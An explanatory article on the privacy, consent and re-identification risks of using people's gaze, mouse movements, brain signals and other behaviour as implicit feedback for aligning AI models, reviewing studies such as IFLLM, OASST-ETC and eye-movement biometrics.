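# Privacy and Consent When Human Gaze, Mouse and Other Behavioural Signals Are Used to Align AI Models

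## How recorded behaviour becomes a training signal for AI models

Alignment is the attempt to make an AI model behave as people want. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely heavily on human judgements. People compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers have also begun to infer preferences from where people look while reading an answer, how they move the mouse, or what electrodes on their scalp pick up. They call this implicit feedback, as opposed to explicit feedback, which is a rating, ranking or choice that a person gives deliberately.

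A behavioural signal is a time-stamped recording of someone's eyes, hands, face, skin or brain activity. Unlike a rating, which shows a developer little beyond which answer someone liked, it can also help identify the person and contain clues about their health, origin and state of mind. Collecting these recordings to train a model therefore raises questions of consent, data protection law and security that hardly arise with a thumbs-up button.

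### Training on human preferences

Training on human feedback starts from a model that can already follow instructions and then takes three steps. First, annotators (the people whose judgements or reactions supply the training signal) see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that projects often let annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer, though developers commonly reduce the rating to a plain choice before training.

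Second, the developer trains a reward model, which predicts which output people prefer. It is usually a language model with its output changed to a single number, a score. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the recorded comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly by one point adds 0.31 to the sum, and a pair it ranks wrongly by one point adds 1.31, so wrong rankings account for most of the correction.

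Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on generating preference data efficiently, describes it as merging the second and third steps into one supervised learning task. The developer trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the model.

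### Why developers want implicit feedback

Few users explicitly rate an AI model's responses. In *DRIFT*, a method for training on users' complaints, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions. Explicit feedback can be even rarer inside companies. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The tone of their follow-up messages gave a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns.

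Developers can pay people to compare a model's answers, but this is expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with delivery typically spread over six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a good part of the early batches. Having another language model compare the answers costs far less. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisier but less biased than AI-made data, and leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Developers therefore have a reason to want human judgements that people can supply without extra effort.

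There is also a scientific argument for using recorded behaviour. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) call explicit feedback "low-bandwidth". A person gives one verdict after the event, and their moment-by-moment reactions before it go unrecorded.

Behaviour is ambiguous, however. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example that people who ask factual questions often copy a good answer into a document, while people in casual conversation rarely copy anything, whether or not they are satisfied. The fact that someone didn't copy an answer therefore doesn't prove that they disliked it. Researchers tend to collect some explicit choices as well, to learn what the behaviour means. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak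 Your Preference*, had crowd workers state their preferences while a website logged their gaze and mouse movements. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, had volunteers press a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" while an electrode cap recorded their brain activity. So, at least in these projects, implicit feedback adds to the personal data that a developer holds instead of replacing the ratings.

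### The signals and the sensors that record them

A laboratory eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where on the screen a person is looking, after a short calibration in which the person looks at known points. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used one to record people comparing chatbot answers. The same device measures pupil size, which varies with light and mental effort. An ordinary webcam can also estimate gaze, but less precisely. Chang and colleagues used WebGazer, a browser library that learns during calibration how the image of each person's eyes corresponds to positions on the screen. They enlarged the text and line spacing to compensate for some of the lost precision.

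Recording mouse and keyboard activity requires no added hardware. A script in a web page can read the pointer's position and record when each key is pressed and released. None of the alignment studies described here uses typing rhythm as a signal. Chang and colleagues estimate when a worker is typing only to exclude those periods from some of their gaze and mouse measures.

The remaining signals come mostly from the body's surface. Two electrodes on the fingertips measure skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses a cap of electrodes to measure small voltages on the scalp. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses EEG to detect the brain's response when someone watches a robot make a mistake. Recording facial expressions requires only a camera. Chang and colleagues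 name facial expression as a likely future input, and Mihić Zidar and colleagues filmed their participants during the EEG sessions but did not decode their expressions.

| Signal | Sensor | Readings per second | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Laboratory eye tracker | 60 | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues (OASST-ETC) |
| Gaze | Webcam with browser software | about 10 | Chang and colleagues |
| Pupil size | Laboratory eye tracker | 60 | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues (OASST-ETC) |
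| Mouse position | Script in a web page | about 10 | Chang and colleagues |
| Typing | Keyboard | one entry per key event | none of these |
| Skin conductance | Two finger electrodes | 256 | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues (OASST-ETC) |
| Brain activity | 64 scalp electrodes | 1,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Brain activity | 64 scalp electrodes | 500 | Mihić Zidar and colleagues |
| Brain activity | 32 scalp electrodes | 1,000, later cut to 256 | Kim and colleagues, reusing public data |
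| Facial expression | Webcam | commonly about 30 frames | filmed, not decoded, by Mihić Zidar and colleagues |

The volumes differ enormously. A 64-electrode cap at 1,000 readings per second produces 64,000 numbers every second, against ten screen positions from a webcam.

### One gaze recording, from camera to reward model

When a person reads an answer in a laboratory like the one behind OASST-ETC, the eye tracker records a row of data sixty times a second. Each row contains the time, the horizontal and vertical position of the gaze on the screen, and a code for whether the tracker found the eyes. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (Jakobi, Reich and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reading datasets, treats these rows as the first of three processing stages.

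At the second stage, software groups the rows into fixations, short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot and takes in text, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. One common algorithm treats consecutive samples as a fixation if they all fall inside a small window on the screen. Others look for stretches in which the eye moves slowly. The result also depends on settings such as the minimum duration of a fixation. At 60 samples per second, a minimum of 50 milliseconds requires about three consecutive samples. A minimum of 150 milliseconds requires about nine, so shorter pauses drop out of the data.

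The third stage ties fixations to words. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took a screenshot of each answer, used character recognition to draw a box around every word, and assigned each fixation to the nearest box. They also corrected for vertical drift, a common fault in which the recorded position slips onto the line above or below. From the matched fixations they computed reading measures. Suppose the reader's eye rests on a word for 200 milliseconds, jumps back to an earlier word for 100, returns for 150, and then moves on to the right. The usual measures for that word are:

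- first fixation duration, the length of the first pause: 200 milliseconds
- total reading time, all pauses on the word together: 350 milliseconds
- number of fixations: 2
- go-past time, everything from the first landing until the eye moves on to the right: 450 milliseconds

A reward model can take gaze measures as input alongside the text. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), a small neural network turns the measures for each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers the same length as the one the language model uses to represent text. The reward model then receives either the gaze and text vectors added together or the gaze vectors followed by the text vectors. The gaze measures came from software that predicts how people would read a text, so the project needed no new recordings.

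Chang and colleagues do not use fixations, which suits the coarser webcam data. For each answer, they compute figures such as the time spent looking at it, the furthest character reached, and the average reading position in each of 20 time windows. They do the same for the mouse. From these figures and text length, they select the 50 most informative and feed them to a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicts which of two answers the worker preferred, and DPO trains language models on those predictions.

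Brain signals can be used more directly. Kim and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability p that the observer has just noticed an error, and they use 1 − p as part of the reward for a simulated robot arm. Zhang and colleagues use a classifier to estimate a viewer's satisfaction with an image. If the estimate is below 0.5, the system rewrites the prompt and tries again. This adjusts the output for one person without changing the image model's weights, although the classifier was trained on ten people's recordings.

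### Where the personal data sit

Personal data take a different form at each stage of this process, and a promise that holds at one stage may not cover the next.

The process starts with a sensor stream, such as webcam images, which show a person's face and whatever is behind it. Chang and colleagues state that they did not record video; the website kept only the positions that the software computed from the webcam images. Mihić Zidar and colleagues stored the webcam view, voice and screen content alongside the EEG.

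The raw log is the most detailed lasting record of how the person moved. It holds timestamped positions, voltages or keystrokes, usually with an identifier, which in Chang and colleagues' project was the worker's account number on the crowdsourcing platform. The features computed from the log are far more compact (50 numbers for a pair of answers in that project), but they still describe how one individual reads.

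Preference labels come with context that can reveal more about workers than the labels alone. On Chang and colleagues' site, workers typed their own questions on topics they had picked, summarised each conversation, and gave demographic details when they first signed up.

In later stages of training, the data no longer resemble records of individual people. The reward model contains parameters that the developer fitted to many people's recordings, and the aligned model is one step further from those recordings. In Chang and colleagues' pipeline, all the gaze and mouse data for a pair of answers reach the aligned model as a single predicted preference with a degree of confidence, which carries much less information than the raw log. A drawback for privacy is that the pipeline's reward model needs behavioural data each time it scores an answer, so every further round of training requires new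 recordings of people. A reward model that uses predicted gaze avoids this.

The last stage is the public dataset, which can contain a copy of any earlier stage. Jakobi and colleagues encourage researchers to publish the raw samples, because nobody can rerun the later steps without them. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues released all three stages for OASST-ETC, along with the skin conductance data. Other researchers can then train models on the published recordings. Kim and colleagues trained a robot on the brain activity of 12 people from another team's experiment, and the gaze predictor that OASST-ETC uses for comparison was trained on three older reading datasets.

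### Who the people are

Four groups supply these recordings, and they are not equally free to say no.

Laboratory volunteers are the most free to refuse. Those in OASST-ETC gave written consent, heard an explanation of the study on arrival, and could skip up to 15 of their 45 prompts. Volunteers can also tell when they are wearing finger electrodes or an EEG cap. Someone who declines gives up a modest payment, such as the €15 an hour that Mihić Zidar and colleagues paid.

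Crowd workers give consent on a web page, and they do the work for income. On Chang and colleagues' site, new workers saw the consent request in the opening questionnaire but received the password they needed for payment only at the end, so anyone who stopped halfway was not paid. The researchers at first admitted only workers with the platform's "master" status, and later those with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate. Workers who depend on such a record have a reason to finish what they start, even if they come to dislike being watched.

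Employees depend on the organisation that records them. Nam and colleagues analysed logs that accumulated automatically on Google's servers as developers used a work tool. The logs contained only text, but employees would be in the same position if gaze or mouse data were recorded. To refuse, they may have to avoid a standard tool or explain why to a manager.

Ordinary users are the largest group and often the least aware that their behaviour is being collected. Wang and colleagues trained models on real ChatGPT conversations in which people had complained about an answer, hoping to get a better one. Users who object to such collection can leave the service, but only if they know about it, and whether a browser alerts them depends on the signal. A browser asks for permission before a page turns on the camera, but not before the page reads pointer movements or the timing of keys pressed in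 it. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse movements, or even eye movements, without users' consent.

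## Deciding whether the signal is worth recording

The case for tracking mouse or eye movements depends first on how much the recordings improve a model. If a reward model can predict people's preferences just as well from the text of the answers, a developer has no reason to record anyone. If behaviour does help, a less revealing signal may help as much. For example, a developer could log mouse movements instead of using a camera, or count copied answers instead of logging any movement.

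### What mouse and gaze add to the text

The most direct evidence is IFLLM, a dataset that Chang and colleagues built with their crowdsourcing website and published in June 2026. Workers picked Wikipedia topics they had probably heard of but did not know well, then asked one or two language models at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. The website logged gaze and mouse positions about every 0.1 seconds. The final dataset covers 1,336 tasks from 59 workers, after the researchers removed 24 others for weak or non-committal summaries. In 695 tasks, workers saw two answers side by side and chose between them.

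The text alone was a poor predictor of these choices, probably because all the models wrote decent answers and the workers were not experts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the preferred answer 53% of the time, and ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the text, did so 55% of the time. The random forest, which used mouse and gaze measures as well as the lengths of the question and answers, was right 64% of the time, or on about 60 more of the 695 pairs than ModernBERT.

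The true gain is probably smaller. The researchers chose their 50 features by training a forest on all the data, and then ran cross-validation, in which a model trains on four fifths of the pairs and predicts the remaining fifth. The test pairs had therefore already influenced the choice of features, which tends to inflate accuracy. The forest scored 60.7% with all the features. Part of the difference between the two scores may be genuine, because useless features add noise, but 64% is best treated as an upper estimate.

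The comparison also changes both the input and the type of model. When the researchers gave ModernBERT the same behavioural features, written out as text, its accuracy rose from 55% to 59%, though a language model is poorly suited to reading a list of 50 numbers. The cross-validation split the data by question, not by worker, and 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. The forest will therefore often have trained on other choices by the same person it was tested on, so its accuracy for new workers is uncertain.

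Still, behaviour seems to add something. On a separate task, in which workers compared an answer with the previous one, the forest reached 63%, compared with 52% for text, though on only 248 items.

Most of the gain comes from the mouse. Accuracy on the side-by-side pairs fell from 64.2% to 62.7% without gaze data (about ten fewer correct) and to 60.9% without mouse data (about 23 fewer). With 695 pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so gaze may add nothing.

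Chang and colleagues suggest that some of the mouse's value comes from the need to scroll. Long answers overflowed their text box, and workers had to move the pointer into the box to scroll, so the pointer followed the eyes closely. For short answers the two were only weakly related, and the forest relied more on gaze. The time spent on each answer also ranked high among the features, while most of the measures that trace a worker's position through the 20 time windows dropped out, except those for the beginning and end. A log of how far each worker scrolled and how long they stayed might preserve much of the gain without the full trail of the pointer, but nobody has tested this on IFLLM.

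### Whether the gain survives training

An accurate reward model is useful to a developer only if it leads to better answers. Chang and colleagues therefore used each reward model's predictions to train eight small open models, most with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model on the collected answers, then applied a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the DPO step.

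| Source of the preferences | Pairs predicted correctly | Average score gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (ModernBERT) | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Text and behaviour (ModernBERT) | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Mouse and gaze (random forest) | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze (random forest) | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze without mouse (random forest) | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Workers' own stated choices | not applicable | 0.11 |

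The version without gaze did best. Webcam gaze made the reward model slightly more accurate but the trained models worse. The researchers attributed the worse results to the forest overfitting noise in the gaze data. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap between 0.35 and 0.19 is roughly two standard errors. This difference is suggestive, but it could easily shrink if the experiment were repeated.

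The result also varies across models. For GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, the text-only reward model produced a larger gain than the gaze-free one. The 0.35 difference is small on a ten-point scale, and it comes from a single AI judge.

The researchers ran a small check of the AI judge against people, spending $270 to have crowd workers rate Llama 3.2 3B's answers to 30 questions. The workers gave significantly higher overall ratings after the model was trained on mouse and gaze, and no higher ratings after it was trained on text. The check left out the gaze-free version, which matters most for privacy. Its results also conflict with the AI judge's scores for the same model on all 300 questions, which rose by 0.54 after training on text and by 0.38 after training on mouse and gaze together. Pairs of workers agreed only weakly, so 30 questions are too few to show which result is right.

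Training on workers' stated choices improved the models less than training on a random forest's imperfect predictions of those choices. Chang and colleagues attribute this to confidence. Each prediction comes with a probability, which their DPO variant can use, but a stated choice does not, so they trained on the stated choices with a different variant. If they are right, a developer could get some of the benefit by asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, as many projects already do. This would reveal far less about annotators than a sensor would, and is worth testing before anyone installs one.

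### Whether a better eye tracker would help

Webcam gaze is imprecise, which might explain why it performed poorly in IFLLM. OASST-ETC offers a partial test of this explanation, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a laboratory eye tracker, recording 24 people at 60 readings per second. Each person judged pairs of answers to 30 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had rated. Three people judged each set of prompts, and the researchers averaged their reading measures.

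Readers spent longer on each word of the rejected answers, and the differences were statistically significant but small. The effect size, which is the average difference between the two answers divided by the spread of those differences, was 0.20 for total reading time, 0.18 for the first fixation and 0.17 for the number of fixations. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.20 means that the rejected answer took longer per word in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On the 107 pairs where the readers were unanimous, the effect sizes were slightly larger, from 0.20 to 0.26.

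Even these figures are hard to interpret. The "rejected" labels come from the original dataset, not from the 24 readers, so the analysis compares one group's eye movements with another group's opinions. The preferred answers were also much longer, and people may skim long answers whether they like them or not, which would lower the time per word. The researchers did not train a reward model on the recordings, so OASST-ETC cannot show how much laboratory gaze would improve one.

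A developer also can't treat long looks as approval or disapproval without collecting some stated preferences in the same setting. In IFLLM, people tended to spend more total time on the answer they liked. In OASST-ETC, participants spent more time per word on the answer that others had rejected. Both can be true because total time grows with the length of the answer, while time per word does not.

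### Using predicted gaze instead of recording people

GazeReward, the method from *Seeing Eye to AI*, uses gaze that software predicts from the text. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested it with three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On OpenAssistant conversations, accuracy rose from about 66% with text alone to between 70% and 72% with the best gaze settings. On HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, it rose from about 54% to between 59% and 62%.

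They also report relative improvements of more than 40% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, but from a very weak starting point. The text-only version of Mistral 7B got 41% of the comparisons right, which is worse than guessing, and the gaze version got 60%.

The reason this works is not obvious. The software computes its estimates from the same text the reward model reads, so they contain nothing about what any particular person thought of an answer. They may pass on general knowledge about which words readers look at longest. But the gaze version also has an extra neural network to process the estimates, which the text-only version lacks, so some of the gain may come from that network. OASST-ETC gives another reason for doubt. When the researchers ran one of the two gaze predictors on the same answers, the difference in total reading time shrank from 0.20 to 0.12, and on the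 unanimous pairs no difference was significant.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined the method in November 2026. People take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, and more of it on the right when they read English. The researchers therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. A neighbour at distance d receives a share proportional to

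exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the spread. Training finds one width for the left and another for the right. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on OpenAssistant rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. On a third dataset, UltraFeedback, it rose from 65.7% to 74.2%.

These gains are measured against the older form of predicted gaze, not against text alone. The older form was also unstable. Its accuracy on OpenAssistant varied by about five points (one standard deviation) between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A version with the same width on both sides scored 74.2%, almost as much as the lopsided one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from smoothing noisy estimates, and little from imitating the asymmetry of human attention.

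GazeReward states in its impact statement that there are "no privacy concerns" because the gaze is synthetic. This overlooks the people whose eye movements were used to train the gaze predictors. They took part in five academic reading studies, Dundee, GECO, ZuCo 1, ZuCo 2 and Provo. One predictor was trained on the first four datasets, and the other on the two ZuCo datasets and Provo. Predicted gaze therefore reuses recordings made for reading research, so what those volunteers agreed to still matters.

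A third option is to record people once and then stop. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. The researchers used people's fixations to build examples of reasoning that point to the relevant parts of a picture, and trained the model to imitate them. Further training mainly rewarded correct answers and used no gaze data. The finished model needs only the image and the question.

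### Brain signals as rewards for robots

The work on brain signals concerns robots, and it is further from practical use. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. As in Kim, Shin and Lee's robot experiment, a classifier estimates from EEG the probability p that an observer has just noticed an error. The arm's reward at each step is

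task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

so a probable mistake lowers the reward and a probably sound move raises it. With a weight α of 0.3 and p at 0.9, the arm loses 0.12.

Without brain signals, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. Success rose to 37% when the signals were given a weight of 0.3 and fell to 14% at 0.5, where the arm became overcautious. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points, so the ranking of neighbouring weights is unreliable.

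*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on a closely related method, provides a more useful comparison. Late in training, the robot arm succeeded 39% of the time with brain signals, never with a reward based only on success and collisions, and 54% of the time with a reward that an engineer had written to favour a good path. Writing such a reward takes expert effort but requires no brain data.

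Both projects reused the 12 people's recordings from another team's experiment. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so the recorded reactions can't have been to what it did. The experiments show that a learning algorithm can cope with an error signal as noisy as EEG. Researchers still need to test whether a live observer's brain would supply a signal helpful enough for anyone to accept the expense of the equipment and the loss of privacy.

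### Copying, editing and signs in the conversation

Products already record some behaviour that needs no sensor, such as copying an answer. To allow for satisfied users who copy nothing, the method in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* estimates two probabilities for each answer, one that the user is satisfied and one that a satisfied user would copy it. Suppose that these are 60% and 50%. The chance of a copy is then 30%, and if no copy follows, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

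(0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.3) = 43%

The reward model learns from that 43% instead of counting the answer as a failure. This raised the share of variation in the true ratings that the model explained from 15% to 52% on UltraFeedback and from 12% to 31% on HelpSteer.

However, the researchers simulated the copying in these experiments. They took datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which of the good answers people would copy, assuming, as the method does, that a copy always signals approval. Real people also copy answers by accident, or to show a colleague a bad answer.

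Edits may be more informative, because they show what the user wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats each edit as three training signals: a preference for the edited text over the original, an example to imitate, and a negative reward based on the amount of change.

The conversation itself can also show that a user is dissatisfied. *TRACE* (2026), which looks for failures in AI agents, lists signs such as rephrasing a question, repeating it, showing frustration or abruptly changing the subject. Each sign has a weight of up to 1.0, which the system multiplies by its confidence that the sign is present. It investigates a session if the highest result is at least 0.7. For example, a rephrased question with a weight of 0.8 and a confidence of 90% scores 0.72, which is enough. Because only the highest result counts, a sign with a weight of 0.5 can't trigger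 an investigation however often it appears.

These signals can still be harmful even though none of them involves a camera or electrodes. An edited medical letter, for example, may reveal more about someone than the path of their mouse. The advantage of these signals is that the service usually has to process the text anyway, so using it for training adds a new purpose but no new kind of recording.

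There is less evidence on dwell time, meaning how long someone stays on an answer. The closest evidence comes from IFLLM, where time measures taken from gaze and mouse logs ranked highly. A web page could measure time and scrolling without storing positions. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of when an AI assistant should offer help, a script in the browser summarised pointer movement and sent the server three numbers for each task: how often the pointer reversed direction vertically, how often it hovered for more than half a second, and the total hovering time. At IFLLM's logging rate, 90 seconds of mouse movement would instead produce about 900 positions.

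### Choosing the smallest useful set

A team can turn all this into a procedure, ideally with a small group of informed volunteers before it records anyone else:

1. Name the gain. State what should improve, by how much, and who will judge it. The measure should be the quality of the trained model's answers, since IFLLM's most accurate reward model did not produce the best ones. The baseline should include stated preferences with a rating of their strength.
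2. Drop one signal at a time. Retrain without gaze, then without the mouse, and so on, and replace detailed logs with totals where possible. Choose features without looking at the test data, and test on people who supplied none of the training data.
3. Keep the least revealing set that preserves the gain. If two sets perform about equally well, the burden of proof lies with the one that records more.

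The second step needs more data than these studies had. Suppose two reward models disagree on 15% of pairs and one is truly better by 1.5 points, the apparent contribution of gaze in IFLLM. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 5,200 pairs, over seven times as many as IFLLM has. A benefit so small that it takes thousands of extra comparisons to detect is a weak reason to record people's gaze with a camera.

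A team applying this procedure to IFLLM would drop the webcam first, because the models trained without gaze scored higher. It would keep the mouse log for now, although the evidence for it is modest. The next experiment should replace the mouse log with scrolling depth and time per answer, and then with a simple question about how strongly the worker prefers one answer. Laboratory gaze and EEG are not yet worth recording, since neither has improved a language model in the experiments above. Predicted gaze is worth trying before either of them, if the team compares it with a text-only model of the same size.

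## Checking whether a recording can identify the person

A team that records mouse or gaze data will usually replace names and account numbers with codes. The codes protect people only if nobody can recognise them from their behaviour. Security researchers have spent about twenty years teaching software to do just that, in the hope of unlocking devices without passwords and noticing when a stranger takes over someone's computer. They call such signals behavioural biometrics. (The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has its own definition of biometric data, which a recording of this kind may or may not meet.)

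To re-identify someone, an attacker needs both the coded recording and a reference recording labelled with the person's name. The reference might come from a headset, a workplace login system or another dataset. Without a reference recording, the attacker can still work out which sessions in a dataset belong to the same person, even if the developer gave each session a new code.

Being able to identify the person does not help the developer. When Chang and colleagues gave their random forest an input showing which of the five most active workers had made each choice, it did not predict people's preferences any better.

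### How an eye-movement identity check works

Much recent work relies on a neural network from *Eye Know You Too* (2022), a paper by Dillon Lohr and Oleg Komogortsev. *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (2025), which tests a way of hiding identity in gaze data, still calls the network the state of the art and uses it as the attacker. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, applied it to 9,202 people. Their check works like this:

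1. Software converts the gaze positions into velocities, the speed at which the eye turns horizontally and vertically. It caps them at 1,000 degrees per second to limit the effect of faulty readings.
2. It cuts the recording into five-second pieces. At 72 readings per second, each piece has 360 time steps.
3. The network turns each piece into an embedding, here a list of 128 numbers, and the software averages the embeddings from one recording.
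4. The software compares this average with a stored embedding from an earlier recording, and accepts the two as a match if they are similar enough.

The measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the two-number lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96.

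The network is trained on recordings from thousands of people and learns to give similar embeddings to recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones to recordings of different people. The researchers then test it on people whose recordings were not used in training. An attacker therefore doesn't need to train a network on the target, because one short reference recording is enough to make the comparison.

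### Measuring how often the check fails

The false acceptance rate is the share of comparisons between different people's recordings that the software wrongly judges to be a match. The false rejection rate is the share of comparisons between recordings of the same person that it wrongly judges not to match. Requiring recordings to be more similar to count as a match lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is 0% for a perfect check and 50% for guessing.

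These rates describe verification, in which someone claims to be a particular person and the software accepts or rejects the claim. In identification, the software compares a recording with everyone in a pool and returns the closest match. The usual measure is the rank-1 identification rate, the share of searches in which the closest match is the right person. In a pool of N people, a random guess is right 1/N of the time, or 1.7% of the time with 59 people.

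Identification, unlike verification, gets harder as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone similar. Lohr and colleagues confirmed this with real recordings. As the pool grew from 250 to 5,000 people, the rank-1 rate for identification fell, while the equal error rate for verification stayed between 0.41% and 0.45%.

An employer who suspects that a particular employee produced a recording only has to verify that the two match. This is easier than identification, where someone downloads a public dataset and tries to work out who is in it.

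### The study of 9,202 headset users

Meta gave Lohr and colleagues access to recordings from a virtual reality headset with eye tracking about as good as the Quest Pro's. The researchers trained a neural network on recordings of 6,747 people and tested it on recordings of the other 2,455 watching a dot jump around. No larger study appears to have been done since, so this one remains the baseline for gaze.

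| What the network receives | Equal error rate, 5 seconds | Equal error rate, 20 seconds | False rejections at 1 false acceptance in 50,000, 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, one eye | 24.21% | 8.53% | 99.2% |
| Line of sight, both eyes | 13.14% | 3.73% | 93.1% |
| Calibration difference only, both eyes | 1.23% | 0.27% | 45.6% |
| Line of sight and optical axis, both eyes | 0.46% | 0.08% | 17.7% |
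| The same, with four networks and longer training | 0.17% | 0.04% | 2.4% |

The last column uses a security standard from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. It allows at most one false acceptance in 50,000 and 3% false rejections. Only the version in the bottom row meets it. With the line of sight alone, the software has an equal error rate of only 3.73%, but it rejects the right person more than nine times out of ten at the standard's false acceptance rate.

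Training the network on more people also reduces its errors. With the line of sight of both eyes, the equal error rate was 19.16% after training on 250 people, 6.23% with 1,000 and 4.07% with 6,000. The largest public datasets that Lohr and colleagues list contain only a few hundred people. An outsider with public data would therefore do worse than a headset maker with recordings from thousands of customers, at least with a sensor of this quality.

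A better sensor partly compensates for this. *Eye Know You Too* reports an equal error rate of 3.66% from five seconds of reading recorded with a laboratory eye tracker. Reducing the recordings to 125 samples per second raised the error rate to 8.77%.

### Why calibration data identify people

The error rates in the table fall steeply once the network can infer how the headset was calibrated, because calibration depends on the anatomy of the person's eye. A headset can estimate anyone's optical axis, which runs through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil. The line of sight runs from the most sensitive part of the retina to whatever the person is looking at, and it differs from the optical axis by a small angle that varies from person to person. Calibration gives the software the conversion from a person's optical axis to their line of sight.

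A network that receives both axes can recover this conversion by comparing them. The difference between the axes alone gives an equal error rate of 0.27%, far lower than the line of sight gives. Lohr and colleagues suggest that the angle between the axes may be highly distinctive. If so, the network recognises people partly by a physical trait rather than by their behaviour.

However, the study probably overstates how well this would work in practice. Each person calibrated the headset only once, at the start of a single session of about 20 minutes, so the stored recording and the new one share the same calibration result, including any errors. A second calibration on another day would give slightly different numbers, because the headset would sit differently or the person would follow the dots less carefully. The same problem affects the finding that the check works equally well when people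 follow a gliding dot, because the network again had both axes and the calibration doesn't change with the task.

*Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025) also names calibration and changing behaviour as obstacles to recognising people over time. But *Eye Know You Too* found that embeddings remained recognisable for about three years, so a team shouldn't assume that eye-movement recordings become anonymous as they get older.

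An alignment project should treat calibration files as identifying data. For IFLLM, these would include the model that WebGazer fitted to each worker's eyes. Nobody seems to have tested how well such a model identifies the worker, but a team rarely needs the model after computing the gaze positions.

### What the error rates mean for a pool of people

The expected number of false matches in a search is the number of other people in the pool multiplied by the false acceptance rate.

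If an attacker searched a pool of 10,000 people at a false acceptance rate of one in 50,000, they would expect 10,000 / 50,000 = 0.2 false matches, with about an 18% chance of at least one. With the best version of the headset check, the right person would match 97.6% of the time. A lone match would therefore usually be correct if the person is in the pool, but any match would be false if they aren't.

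Suppose the attacker has only the line of sight of one eye and a pool of 59 people, the number in IFLLM. At the equal error rate of 8.53%, about five of the other 58 people (58 × 0.0853) would match by mistake. The right person would match about 91% of the time, so the attacker would have a shortlist of about six. That doesn't identify anyone by itself, but Chang and colleagues also asked workers for demographic details, and a known age or gender could shorten the list. In a pool of 10,000, the same error rate would produce about 853 false matches, too many for the list to be of much use.

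The second example illustrates the arithmetic but is not an estimate for IFLLM, because its error rate comes from a headset rather than a webcam.

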